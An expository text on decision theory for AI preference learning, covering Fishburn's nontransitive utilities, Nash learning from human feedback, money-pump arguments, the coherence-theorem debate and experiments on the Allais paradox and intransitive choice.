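Expected utility is the special case Φ(A, B) = u(A) − u(B), where u(A) is the expected utility of A. These differences add up to zero around any cycle, so they can't all be positive. According to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017), adding transitivity to Fishburn's conditions gives an intermediate theory that ranks by the ratio u(A)/w(A), where w is a second, positive function that is also linear in the probabilities. Adding independence makes w constant, which leaves expected utility.

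Cyclic preferences of Fishburn's kind also violate independence. The three raters prefer X to Y, but suppose we mix each equally with Z:

Φ(½X + ½Z, ½Y + ½Z) = ¼[Φ(X, Y) + Φ(X, Z) + Φ(Z, Y) + Φ(Z, Z)] = ¼(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = −¼

The mixture with Y is now better, which violates consistency. Assuming only a weaker form of independence still rules out cycles. Fishburn shows that the first two conditions imply expected utility when combined with Herstein and Milnor's axiom that someone indifferent between two options remains indifferent when each is mixed 50-50 with the same third option.

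Preferences among gambles can be cyclic even when the ranking of certain outcomes is transitive. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, give an example with three dice, where the higher roll wins. Die A has faces 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4; die B has faces 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6; and die C has faces 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5. A beats B with probability 25/36, B beats C with probability 21/36, and C beats A with probability 21/36. Someone who prefers the die more likely to win therefore has cyclic preferences over the dice, even though they always prefer a higher number to a lower one.

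### A mixture that nothing beats

Among finitely many trajectories and their mixtures, at least one distribution is at least as good as all the others. To see why, imagine a game in which one player chooses A, the other chooses B, and the second pays the first Φ(A, B). Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the most the first player can guarantee equals the least to which the second can hold the first:

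max_A min_B Φ(A, B) = min_B max_A Φ(A, B)

Call this value v. By skew-symmetry, the players' positions are mirror images, so the right-hand side is also −v. Therefore v = 0, and some distribution M satisfies Φ(M, B) ≥ 0 for every B.

For the three raters, M is the even mixture of X, Y and Z. It scores ⅓(0 − 1 + 1) = 0 against X, and also scores 0 against Y and Z. By linearity, M is as good as every other mixture of the three.

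The weights differ when the majorities differ in size. In a three-way cycle, Fishburn gives each option a weight proportional to the strength of preference between the other two. Suppose 40% of raters share the first ranking in the table, 35% the second and 25% the third. The majority margins are then 0.30 for X over Y, 0.50 for Y over Z and 0.20 for Z over X, so M gives X, Y and Z weights of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Against X, for example, M scores 0.20 × (−0.30) + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.

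Brandl and Brandt apply the same method to 100 delegates choosing among four budget proposals. Each proposal loses to another by majority vote, but a mixture with weights of 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 0 is unbeaten, and remains so if the fourth proposal is withdrawn. Here mixing means dividing the money, so the delegates can carry out the compromise without a lottery.

### Whether the choice stays best later

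With a finite horizon, every policy is equivalent to a mixture of finitely many deterministic ones, so the minimax argument also gives a policy that is unbeaten from the start. Colaço Carr and colleagues call a policy optimal only if it is also unbeaten from every later attainable history.

The earlier calculation shows how this can fail. Suppose that half of the time roadworks force the robot through the park, which gives Z, and otherwise it can choose X or Y. At the start, planning to choose Y is better than planning to choose X by ¼. It is also better than any random choice between them, because its advantage is proportional to the probability of choosing X. But once the robot knows that the roads are open, X is better than Y by two votes to one. No policy is best both at the start and after the robot learns that the roads are open, so none is optimal.

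The reversal occurs because Φ compares independent draws from the two plans. It can compare Y under one plan with Z under the other, even though the same roadworks would affect both. If raters compared the plans only under the same road conditions, X would win whenever the roads were open, and the plans would tie otherwise. But this would ignore the raters' preferences between Z and the other two routes.

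Randomizing creates a related difficulty. If the robot draws X from the even mixture, most raters would rather it switched to Z. The robot has to stick with X, even though the reasons for randomizing no longer favour X.

Gilbert and Spanjaard call an agent resolute if it chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it, and sophisticated if it works backwards from the choices it expects to make later. In the roadworks example, a resolute robot chooses Y and a sophisticated one chooses X. An expected-utility maximizer is both resolute and sophisticated. A sophisticated agent with cyclic preferences can also be money-pumped, so Gilbert and Spanjaard study resolute ones. They show that linear programming can find an unbeaten randomized plan in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. Without randomization there may be no unbeaten plan, and finding the plan that loses by the smallest margin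 is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

### Learning from human feedback as a game

Researchers applied Fishburn's utilities to reinforcement learning before the current interest in language models. *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) used game theory to compute unbeaten policies for finite-horizon tasks. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2016) adapted fictitious play, a method in which each player responds to the opponent's past behaviour.

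*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and others with the first work on human feedback to seek a policy whose trajectories people prefer to those of any other policy. Munos and colleagues developed the idea for language models. They replace the reward model, which gives each response a score, with a preference model, which estimates the probability P that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If Φ = 2P − 1, this equilibrium is the unbeaten mixture.

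They illustrate the difference with three responses and three types of rater. The first type prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. On every other pair, each type is evenly split. The types make up 31%, 34.5% and 34.5% of the population. A reward model scores response 1 slightly higher than the other two, so maximizing reward always produces it. The equilibrium instead assigns responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.345, 0.345 and 0.31. If the first type became slightly more common than the others, the reward maximizer would switch entirely to response 2, while the equilibrium would barely change.

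Munos and colleagues consider the equilibrium better aligned with a diverse population. The example supports their claim about stability more clearly than this one, because randomizing doesn't give each person the response they prefer.

Their model treats the answer to a prompt as a single choice, and it compares policies only on the same prompt. The best mixture for each prompt is therefore also best overall, and the conflict in the roadworks example doesn't arise. It could arise in a long conversation or a task with many steps.

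*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) replaces the two players with a single policy that plays against itself. Each trajectory's reward is the proportion of the policy's other trajectories that it beats. In tests, this method was more robust to intransitive and noisy preferences than earlier methods.

Self-play may still fail to converge. Suppose a policy chooses X half of the time and Y and Z a quarter of the time each. With the three raters from the table, the chances of being preferred to a random draw from this policy are 0.50 for X, 0.46 for Y and 0.54 for Z. Learning makes Z more common, which favours Y, and as Y becomes more common, that favours X. The policy can circle the even mixture without reaching it. In many such methods, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing those policies takes a lot of memory for a large language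 model. Munos and colleagues avoid this by training against a blend of the current policy and the initial one. They prove that, when all the response probabilities can be adjusted separately, the final policy converges to the equilibrium of a game that penalizes departures from the initial policy.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a more realistic setting, in which adjustable parameters determine the policy. It proves that simple self-play converges with high probability, but also identifies a possible instability. To address this, it adds a stabilizing step and proves a similar guarantee for the combined method. It also discusses a more practical version, Nash Prox, and applies the method to language models. Outside machine learning, *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) uses Fishburn's utilities to study how to assign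 items by lottery.

### Whose preferences the cycle represents

The best case for allowing cycles comes from group decisions. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and individuals may rank them in any order, only a dictatorship can always produce a transitive group ranking that respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options based only on how individuals rank those two.

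Brandl and Brandt show that Arrow's conditions are compatible with treating individuals equally if the group can choose mixtures and its preferences need not be transitive. Under their assumptions, the only rule that satisfies all these conditions compares mixtures by majority margins, as in the calculations above. They also argue that consistent choice doesn't require transitivity, because the group can always choose an unbeaten mixture, and removing unused options doesn't change that choice.

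A serious drawback of the rule is that it requires each individual to prefer whichever mixture is more likely to give the better outcome, regardless of how much better. A rater who prefers arriving on time to arriving late, and arriving late to a collision, would have to prefer a 51% chance of arriving on time and a 49% chance of a collision to a certain late arrival. Few people would accept this for a delivery robot.

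The main reply to the group argument is that a group's preferences can be cyclic even when no member's are. All three raters in the table have a coherent goal, and the cycle appears only when someone counts their votes. The group's cycle is therefore weak evidence that a single agent's goal should be cyclic. *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (Fishburn, 1991) describes a similar disagreement about individuals. Some theorists attribute a person's cycles to error, and others attribute them to reasoned comparison. The designer who counts criteria has reasons for each choice, but counting, like majority voting, ignores how much better one route is than another.

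Adding up the raters' utilities would give a transitive group ranking, but Brandl and Brandt object that this violates Arrow's second condition. Suppose one rater gives X, Y and Z utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them ⅓, 1 and 0. X has the higher total, by 4/3 to 1. If the first rater's utility for Y rises to ½, Y has the higher total, by 3/2 to 4/3, although neither rater has changed the order of X and Y. A supporter of adding utilities can answer that the group ranking should change, because the first rater now loses less if Y is chosen over X. That answer requires a way to compare strengths of preference between people, and a record of which trajectory each rater prefers doesn't provide one.

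## Whether rationality requires the properties

An agent's preferences can lack any of the six properties, but many decision theorists think a rational agent's preferences would have all six. Their usual argument uses a money pump, a sequence of offers in which an agent follows its own preferences at every step and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the fullest statement, with a sequence for each condition of the expected utility theorem. The agent always knows all the offers in advance, because a rational agent could still lose to someone who knows more. Reflexivity needs no separate argument, since totality implies it.

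### Transitivity

The majority of the three raters in the previous section prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Let X⁻ be route X with a fee, small enough that the majority still prefers X⁻ to Y. The robot is due to take X when a trader makes three offers:

1. Z instead of X. The majority accepts.
2. Y instead of Z. The majority accepts.
3. X⁻ instead of Y. The majority accepts.

The raters have paid for the route they started with, although all three would rather have X for free.

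This sequence fails if the raters look ahead. They can see that they would accept the third offer, so accepting the second leads to X⁻. A majority prefers Z to X⁻, so they stop at Z and pay nothing. But a different sequence works even on raters who look ahead. This time, accepting any offer ends the sequence, and the robot keeps X if the raters refuse all three:

1. X⁻ instead of X.
2. Y instead of X.
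3. Z instead of X.

At the third offer they would take Z. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to Z, and they prefer Y to Z, so they would accept the second. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to Y, and they prefer X⁻ to Y, so they pay the fee immediately.

Gustafsson's argument against cycles rests on these premises:

- A strict preference has some margin, so a small enough fee does not reverse it.
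- The agent reasons backwards from its later choices. It has to trust its own rationality only at points it can reach without an irrational choice.
- What it is rational to choose depends only on the options still ahead. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If preferences force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

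Transitivity also rules out patterns that contain no cycle of strict preferences. For example, someone may be indifferent between a trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the Austin trip and the same Boston trip for $1, but prefer the free Boston trip to the one that costs $1. Gustafsson can turn such patterns into cycles by adding small fees, but only if he assumes that when someone is indifferent between two options, adding a fee to one makes them prefer the other. This person's preferences violate that assumption. Gustafsson replies that if someone remains indifferent after a fee is added, the two options are like an unranked pair, so his argument for totality applies to them.

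He instead uses gambles on three events. Suppose A is better than B, B is at least as good as C, and C is at least as good as A.

| Gamble | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

G₁ is at least as good as G₂ in every event and better in the first. Gustafsson assumes that this makes G₁ better overall. By the same reasoning, G₂ is better than G₃ and G₃ is better than G₁, so the gambles form a cycle.

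For a ranking of trajectory distributions, the argument depends almost entirely on this assumption. If the events are equally likely, the three gambles are the same distribution, so the assumption makes a distribution better than itself even without any trades. Someone who accepts cycles, as in Fishburn's theory, would reject the assumption.

### Totality

Suppose the designer does not rank policies P and Q, and a small fee does not change this. The robot is due to follow P:

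1. A trader offers Q instead of P. The designer does not rank them, so accepting goes against no preference.
2. The trader then offers P⁻, which is P with a small fee, instead of Q. Again, accepting goes against no preference.

The designer may end up with P⁻ after giving up P. But the designer doesn't have to accept either offer, so the trader may just exchange Q for P and earn nothing.

Gustafsson therefore adds a rule of caution. An agent should not choose an option that may lead to something worse than a certain alternative and cannot lead to anything better. Now suppose the trader makes four offers, accepting any of them ends the sequence, and refusing them all keeps P:

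1. P⁻
2. P⁻⁻, which has a larger fee
3. Q
4. Q⁻, which is Q with a small fee

At the fourth offer, the designer might choose either P or Q⁻. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting Q⁻ instead of Q, with no chance of anything better than Q, so the designer would accept Q. The second offer is then a choice between P⁻⁻ and Q, which are unranked, so the designer might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks getting P⁻⁻ instead of P⁻, with no chance of anything better than P⁻, so the designer accepts P⁻.

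The rule of caution needs its own defence. Gustafsson starts from the two-offer sequence, where he takes it to be irrational to end up with P⁻. At least one choice must then be irrational. The second cannot be, because P is no longer available and the designer doesn't prefer Q to P⁻, so the irrational choice must be giving up P. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does later, so giving up P is irrational even if the designer then keeps Q. He also assumes that if a small fee on one of two unranked options leaves them unranked, so does some fee on the other.

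### Consistency and convexity

In 1988, Peter Hammond gave an argument for convexity that does not involve a trader. It concerns decision trees, which represent a problem as a series of choices and chance events. Hammond assumed that an agent treats the rest of a tree as it would treat the same tree on its own. He also assumed that the results an agent finds acceptable depend only on which results are available, not on the shape of the tree. The argument has four steps:

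1. With probability α, the agent will get to choose between A and B. Otherwise it gets C.
2. By the first assumption, it will choose between A and B as if they were the whole problem.
3. By the second assumption, its overall result must be one it would accept in an immediate choice between αA + (1−α)C and αB + (1−α)C, and the reverse must also hold.
4. It therefore ranks the two mixtures in the same way as A and B.

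The assumptions also imply totality and transitivity, since they yield a preference ordering that satisfies independence. Hammond repeats this result in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*. Totality follows easily because he derives preferences from behaviour, and an agent always does something. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticizes his argument but develops a related one in terms of sure loss.

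The corresponding money pump works against the earlier designer with the 8% limit on collision risk, who prefers Q to P before knowing whether the parcel will be ready, but P to Q once it is. Suppose the robot is due to follow Q:

1. At the start of the day, a trader offers to make Q irrevocable for a small fee, which is due whether or not the parcel is ready.
2. If the designer refuses and the parcel is ready, the trader offers a free switch to P.

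The designer would accept the switch, so refusing the first offer means following P. At the start of the day the designer prefers Q and so pays the fee. Refusing both offers would have given the designer Q for free.

Of Gustafsson's arguments, this one uses the fewest premises, only those listed for cycles. It shows that mixing should not reverse a strict preference. Under the "any chance of success" relation, mixing can remove a strict preference, which convexity also rules out. But an agent with that relation can always avoid a result it ranks below one it could have had, because the relation is a total consistent preorder, which guarantees a policy that is best from every attainable history.

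To cover this case, Gustafsson also assumes totality, transitivity and a dominance principle, under which making one possible result of a gamble slightly worse makes the whole gamble worse. Suppose the designer ranks options by whether success is possible and breaks ties by expected cost. A certain on-time arrival costing $1 is then better than a free collision. But if each is mixed equally with a free on-time arrival, both mixtures have a chance of success and the one with the collision is cheaper, so the ranking reverses. The cost tiebreaker therefore makes the relation inconsistent. If the designer starts with the free mixture, and a trader will offer to replace any collision with an on-time arrival for $1, the designer would pay up to 50 cents in advance to prevent that offer. The argument for full convexity therefore applies only to agents that care about something besides the chance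 of success.

Gustafsson describes another sequence for the Allais choices. A coin toss decides which of two exchanges a trader will offer, and the agent would pay a little for either. Together the exchanges cancel out, so the agent would have the same overall probabilities as before but less money. Because the agent foresees this, it pays a smaller fee to avoid both exchanges.

### Interpolation

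Gustafsson claims only to have something close to a money pump for interpolation. He cites a lexicographic ranking that satisfies all the other conditions and cannot be led to a sure loss. This is expected because lexicographic orders are consistent.

His near-miss works as follows for a designer who puts avoiding collisions before everything else, including money:

1. The robot is due to take a route on which it will arrive on time unless there is a collision, which has a one in a billion chance.
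2. A trader offers to remove the risk for $100. The designer accepts.
3. The trader makes the same offer for a risk of one in a trillion, and then for smaller and smaller risks. The designer would pay $100 each time.

The agent pays the trader a fixed sum for a change that almost certainly makes no difference. In the mirror-image case, an agent pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of a prize. Gustafsson considers both payments irrational, but concedes that this premise may be less plausible than the premise that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free.

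The concession matters because the designer's money buys a safer route, and safety is what the designer values most. Calling the payment irrational amounts to saying that tiny risks should not have absolute priority, which is the earlier objection to lexicographic orders. The sequence illustrates that objection but gives it little independent support. Gustafsson also argues for the Archimedean axiom rather than for interpolation itself. The two are equivalent only for total convex preorders, so his case for interpolation depends on the arguments for the other properties.

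### Resolute choice

An agent can avoid most of these sequences by following its plan even where it would choose differently without the plan, which Edward McClennen called resolute choice. Resolute raters would refuse all three offers and keep X, and a resolute designer with the 8% limit would refuse both offers and follow Q. Expected utility maximizers follow their plans without needing such resolve, but Sarin and Wakker (1998) point out that whether agents following other theories can be this consistent has been much debated.

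Resolute choice conflicts with separability, and Gustafsson asks how it is supposed to work. In one version, the agent acts against its current preference. David Gauthier defends this on the grounds that the plan still gives the agent more than it would have had without a plan. Gustafsson objects that this was a reason to adopt the plan, but not a reason to stick to it later, when the agent can abandon the plan and prefers to do so.

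In other versions, the agent changes its preferences or loses the ability to deviate. Gustafsson replies that an agent that has to change its preferences to avoid exploitation has conceded the argument, and that binding itself is an extra option that the original problem did not include and that could be made too expensive to use. This reply is less convincing for the robot, because whoever programs it can usually fix its policy in advance at no extra cost. But fixing the policy doesn't remove the conflict between the designer's preferences in the morning and those once the parcel is ready.

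A further version includes the agent's past in the result, so that getting X⁻ after giving up a free X differs from simply getting X⁻. Mark Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child outright. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother gives her the treat and doesn't toss again, although she earlier preferred tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so a treat given fairly is a different result from one given unfairly. He thinks she can rationally care about that difference, but that it is irrational to care for its own sake about having been money-pumped. Without some limit on which differences count, any sequence of choices could be called rational.

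This reply to money pumps is easier to state with rankings of trajectory distributions. A trajectory records every action, including each refusal of an offer, so the designer can rank two trajectories differently even if both end with the robot on the same route. Because the definitions allow the designer to care about refused offers, a money pump argument needs the extra premise that the designer doesn't, or shouldn't, care about them.

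### The dispute over coherence theorems

AI safety researchers have used similar arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. The coherence argument claims that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The argument concludes that advanced systems will behave like expected utility maximizers because they will avoid dominated strategies. Grace (2021) defends a connection between coherence arguments and goal-directed AI against critics such as Rohin Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

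In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) replies that none of the theorems usually cited supports the first claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes total and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments connect preferences with dominated strategies, but they are not theorems, because they depend on premises that may be false.

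Thornley attacks the premise about totality. He proposes that an agent with unranked options should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. In the four-offer sequence, a designer who has refused Q would also refuse Q⁻, and one who has refused P⁻ would also refuse P⁻⁻. The designer can therefore safely refuse the first offer.

Thornley also argues that this policy never requires the agent to act against a strict preference, if its strict preferences are transitive and it looks ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A. Choosing C would go against a preference only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down A for two worse options.

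Some readers replied that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any result showing that agents must have some property to avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour. The dispute is partly about words, since under either definition a result that assumes totality can't show that agents' preferences must be total.

Gustafsson's book raises a more substantial objection, aimed at a similar policy of following a plan unless one prefers to deviate. At the fourth offer, Q is no longer available and Q⁻ is not worse than P, so it is hard to see why having once refused Q should make choosing Q⁻ irrational. Thornley's argument does not require that choice to be irrational, because the agent avoids the loss if it in fact follows the policy and can predict that it will.

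Chance events cause a different problem. Suppose a coin toss assigns the robot policy P or policy Q, which the designer does not rank, and a trader then offers to swap the assigned policy for the other for a small fee. The designer may trade P for Q⁻ (Q minus the fee) after heads, and Q for P⁻ (P minus the fee) after tails. Neither trade violates Thornley's policy, because Q⁻ is not worse than P and P⁻ is not worse than Q. But a designer who always accepts still has a one-half chance of each policy and always pays the fee, so this plan is worse than always refusing. Thornley's proof does not cover this case, because the designer had turned nothing down before the toss.

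As in the traffic example, the designer can fix this by maximizing the same positively weighted sum of the two utilities throughout. But the agent then behaves like an expected utility maximizer in that environment, which is close to what the coherence argument predicts. The difference is that the designer could have used other weights, and may use them for the next task.

Thornley also says that Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions assume totality and so fail without it. This is true of the arguments for transitivity and the standard form of independence. But Gustafsson's arguments against cycles of strict preference and against mixing that reverses a strict preference do not assume totality, so they also apply to agents that leave some options unranked.

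### Irrational preferences or prudent conduct

Gustafsson and Thornley also draw different kinds of conclusion. Gustafsson wants to show which preferences are irrational, whether or not anyone ever meets such a trader, because *Money-Pump Arguments* holds that an agent's rationality should not depend on the situation it happens to be in. Thornley asks what advanced AI systems will be like, so it matters which situations the systems will face and whether a simple policy prevents losses in them. Unranked options could be irrational, and capable systems could still have them.

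Someone who rejects Gustafsson's premise about possible situations can treat a money pump as practical advice. On this view, the raters should agree on a procedure before they deal with traders, but their majority preferences are not a mistake. Gustafsson replies that if an agent acts well only by ignoring its preferences, something is wrong with the preferences. This reply is stronger against cycles than against unranked options. The raters can keep X only by going against a majority at some point, whereas the designer who leaves P and Q unranked can refuse every offer without going against any preference.

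A sure loss is also not always a sign of bad preferences. Suppose a trader makes an infinite series of offers, each adding a little money, but anyone who accepts them all must return the money and pay a penalty. An agent that prefers more money seems to have a reason to accept every offer. Gustafsson replies that an agent that looks ahead cannot be required to accept them all, because it would then foresee the penalty and refuse the first. But wherever it stops, it gives up a sure gain, so he counts only exploitation as evidence of irrationality, not missed gains. With a finite horizon the problem does not arise, because the agent can accept every offer but the last.

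## Whether observed preferences have the properties

The preferences of actual people and AI systems may not have all six properties, even if a rational agent's would. This matters for learning from feedback because most methods fit a reward function to people's comparisons, and a reward function always ranks distributions by expected utility. Experimenters observe only choices, and choices contain errors, so much of the debate is about whether an apparent violation reflects a preference or a mistake.

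### The Allais choices

The best-known test of convexity comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who proposed two choices in 1953. One is between A and B, and the other is between C and D:

- A: 100 million francs for certain
- B: 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01
- C: 100 million with probability 0.11, and nothing with probability 0.89
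- D: 500 million with probability 0.10, and nothing with probability 0.90

Many people choose A and D. If these choices express strict preferences, they violate convexity. Let M be 100 million for certain, let Z be nothing for certain, and let G be a gamble that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Then:

A = 0.11M + 0.89M

B = 0.11G + 0.89M

C = 0.11M + 0.89Z

D = 0.11G + 0.89Z

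By convexity, A is better than B exactly when M is better than G, and C is better than D exactly when M is better than G. Someone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D.

Given totality, the choices also violate consistency. By totality, at least one of two cases holds:

- If M ≼ G, mixing both with M gives A ≼ B, which contradicts the choice of A.
- If G ≼ M, mixing both with Z gives D ≼ C, which contradicts the choice of D.

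Without totality, a person can leave M and G unranked, and a consistent preorder can then include both choices. Convexity still fails, because under convexity B ≼ A implies G ≼ M, which in turn implies D ≼ C.

Allais also proposed what economists call the common ratio problem. In the usual version, from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979), people choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Of Kahneman and Tversky's participants, 80% took the certain payment, but 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000. Mixing each option in the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing gives the second pair, so this reversal violates consistency even without totality.

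The reversal can leave an agent without an optimal policy, as the mean of the worst half can. If the agent gets nothing with probability 0.75 and otherwise chooses between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, it plans to take the gamble but prefers the certain $3,000 once it has to choose.

### How often people make these choices

*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the A-and-D pattern is fragile. An earlier version of the paper gives the rates for each of 83 experiments, with 9,152 observations in total. These experiments include ones by John Conlisk (1989), by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012), and by Baillon and others (2016).

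| Experiment | Participants | Chose A and D | Chose B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, hypothetical millions | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, the same gambles described in three steps | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, hypothetical millions | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, real payments of up to $28 | 524 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Baillon and others, real payments of up to $23 | 155 | 3.2% | 56.2% |

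Across all experiments with hypothetical payments, the A-and-D pattern was about three times as common as the opposite one. With real payments, the opposite pattern was slightly more common. Which pattern is more common also depends on how the 0.11 probability is divided. Allais moved 0.10 of it to the best outcome and 0.01 to the worst. Experiments that divide it about equally, as Baillon and others did, tend to find the opposite pattern.

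Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that the A-and-D pattern is 13.5 percentage points more common when experimenters describe each gamble as a single list of probabilities than when they describe it in stages or as frequencies. The distributions are the same either way, so if the description changes which gamble a person chooses, no single ranking of distributions can explain that person's choices.

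"Fragile" describes the direction of the violations. Choosing B and C violates convexity just as much as choosing A and D, and in the last row of the table 59% of participants did one or the other. But errors can account for many violations. Someone who maximizes expected utility but makes the wrong choice 20% of the time will violate convexity in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, with the two patterns equally common. An uneven split between the two patterns is therefore better evidence against convexity than a high overall rate of violations.

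### Errors or preferences?

Errors can also produce a lopsided split. In the common ratio problem, the expected utilities in the second pair differ by only a quarter as much as in the first, so people may make more errors there. Suppose someone prefers the certain $3,000 and chooses it 80% of the time, but chooses the 25% chance of $3,000 only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, this person shows the usual reversal in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases and the opposite one in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, even though their preferences are consistent with expected utility.

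In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking for valuations instead of choices. A participant might state which certain payment is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and which payment with a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility, the two amounts are equal. The researchers found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference among 900 participants.

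Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that errors can bias valuations too. They return to choices but use a stricter test, which counts a reversal only if most participants choose the certain payment in the first pair and most choose the riskier gamble in the second. In many models of error, people choose the option they prefer more than half of the time, so errors alone can't reverse a majority. Of 143 experimental designs from an earlier survey, 41% show the usual reversal on this test and 7% show the opposite. On the weaker test, which only asks whether the safer option loses support in the second pair, 79% show the usual reversal.

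The stricter test still relies on an assumption about errors. Suppose two thirds of people prefer the safer option in both pairs, but choose it every time in the first pair and only half of the time in the second. The others prefer the riskier option and never make errors. Then two thirds choose the certain payment in the first pair and two thirds choose the riskier gamble in the second, although everyone's preferences are consistent with expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge this possibility, but show that a more lenient test that allows for it rarely detects violations of expected utility. In 10,000 simulated experiments on people who follow prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities, the lenient test detected a violation in 3 experiments and the stricter test in 9,727.

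The choice of gambles also affects the results. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the stricter test to the experiments with 900 participants, which used a wider range of gambles. Only 10% of the designs showed the usual reversal, and 10% showed the opposite one. They also calculated that a person following one version of prospect theory would reverse in only 383 of 3,645 possible problems. Famous examples therefore make violations of consistency seem more common than they are, but a random selection of gambles can miss a real violation.

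In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024), 2,102 participants gave valuations across 20 combinations of probabilities. Both of Allais's patterns appeared for probabilities close to those in the original examples. At other probabilities, the common ratio effect disappeared and the pattern of choosing A and D reversed. Participants were also often attracted to mixtures. For example, someone may prefer $27 for certain to a 90% chance of $35, but prefer a gamble with a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35 to both. This violates consistency, because the last gamble only replaces a 10% chance of the $27 with a 10% chance of the gamble they like less.

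The most common combination of attitudes accounted for only 15% of observations. About half of the variation in valuations seems to come from differences between people's preferences, and the rest from noise. The evidence that many people violate consistency for some gambles is therefore fairly strong, but no single alternative to expected utility describes most of them.

### Why no experiment can refute interpolation

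Interpolation requires only that some mixture of A and C be exactly as good as B. There are infinitely many mixtures, and an experiment can rule out only finitely many of them.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer prefers a guaranteed late arrival to each of ten gambles between arriving on time and a collision, with collision risks of 1/2, 1/4, and so on down to 1/1,024. These choices are consistent with a lexicographic order, which violates interpolation, but also with a utility function that has u(late) = 0.9995, which satisfies it. Choosing the late arrival at even smaller risks would push the lower bound on u(late) closer to 1 but never reach it. More generally, a utility function can reproduce any finite set of comparisons from a lexicographic order by putting a large enough weight on the first criterion.

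Experiments can't confirm interpolation either. Ten comparisons can narrow down where a break-even point would be, but can't show that one exists. The designer whose two utility functions assign late arrival 0.80 and 0.95 has no break-even point, but would seem to have one if forced to choose every time. By contrast, a few error-free comparisons can refute transitivity, consistency or convexity, although no finite number can establish them for all distributions.

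### Cycles in people's choices

Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the classic experiment on cycles. It used five gambles, in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. People who overlook small differences in probability will take the larger prize when they compare neighbouring gambles, but they may notice the difference between the two extremes and take the better chance, which completes a cycle. Some participants chose this way, but Tversky had picked them for the main experiment because they showed this tendency in a preliminary session, so the experiment doesn't measure how common cycles are.

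Errors also produce cycles. Suppose someone with transitive preferences prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but independently makes an error in each comparison with probability e. A cycle appears if only the comparison of X with Z goes wrong, which has probability e(1−e)², or if only the other two go wrong, which has probability e²(1−e). The total is e(1−e), so with an error rate of 10%, 9% of such triples will look cyclic.

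Repeating each comparison many times helps, but the majority choice can still be misleading. Suppose a person's ranking varies from day to day, and the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY each apply a third of the time. The person then chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each with probability two thirds. These majority choices form a cycle, as in the earlier voting example, even though the person's ranking is transitive every day.

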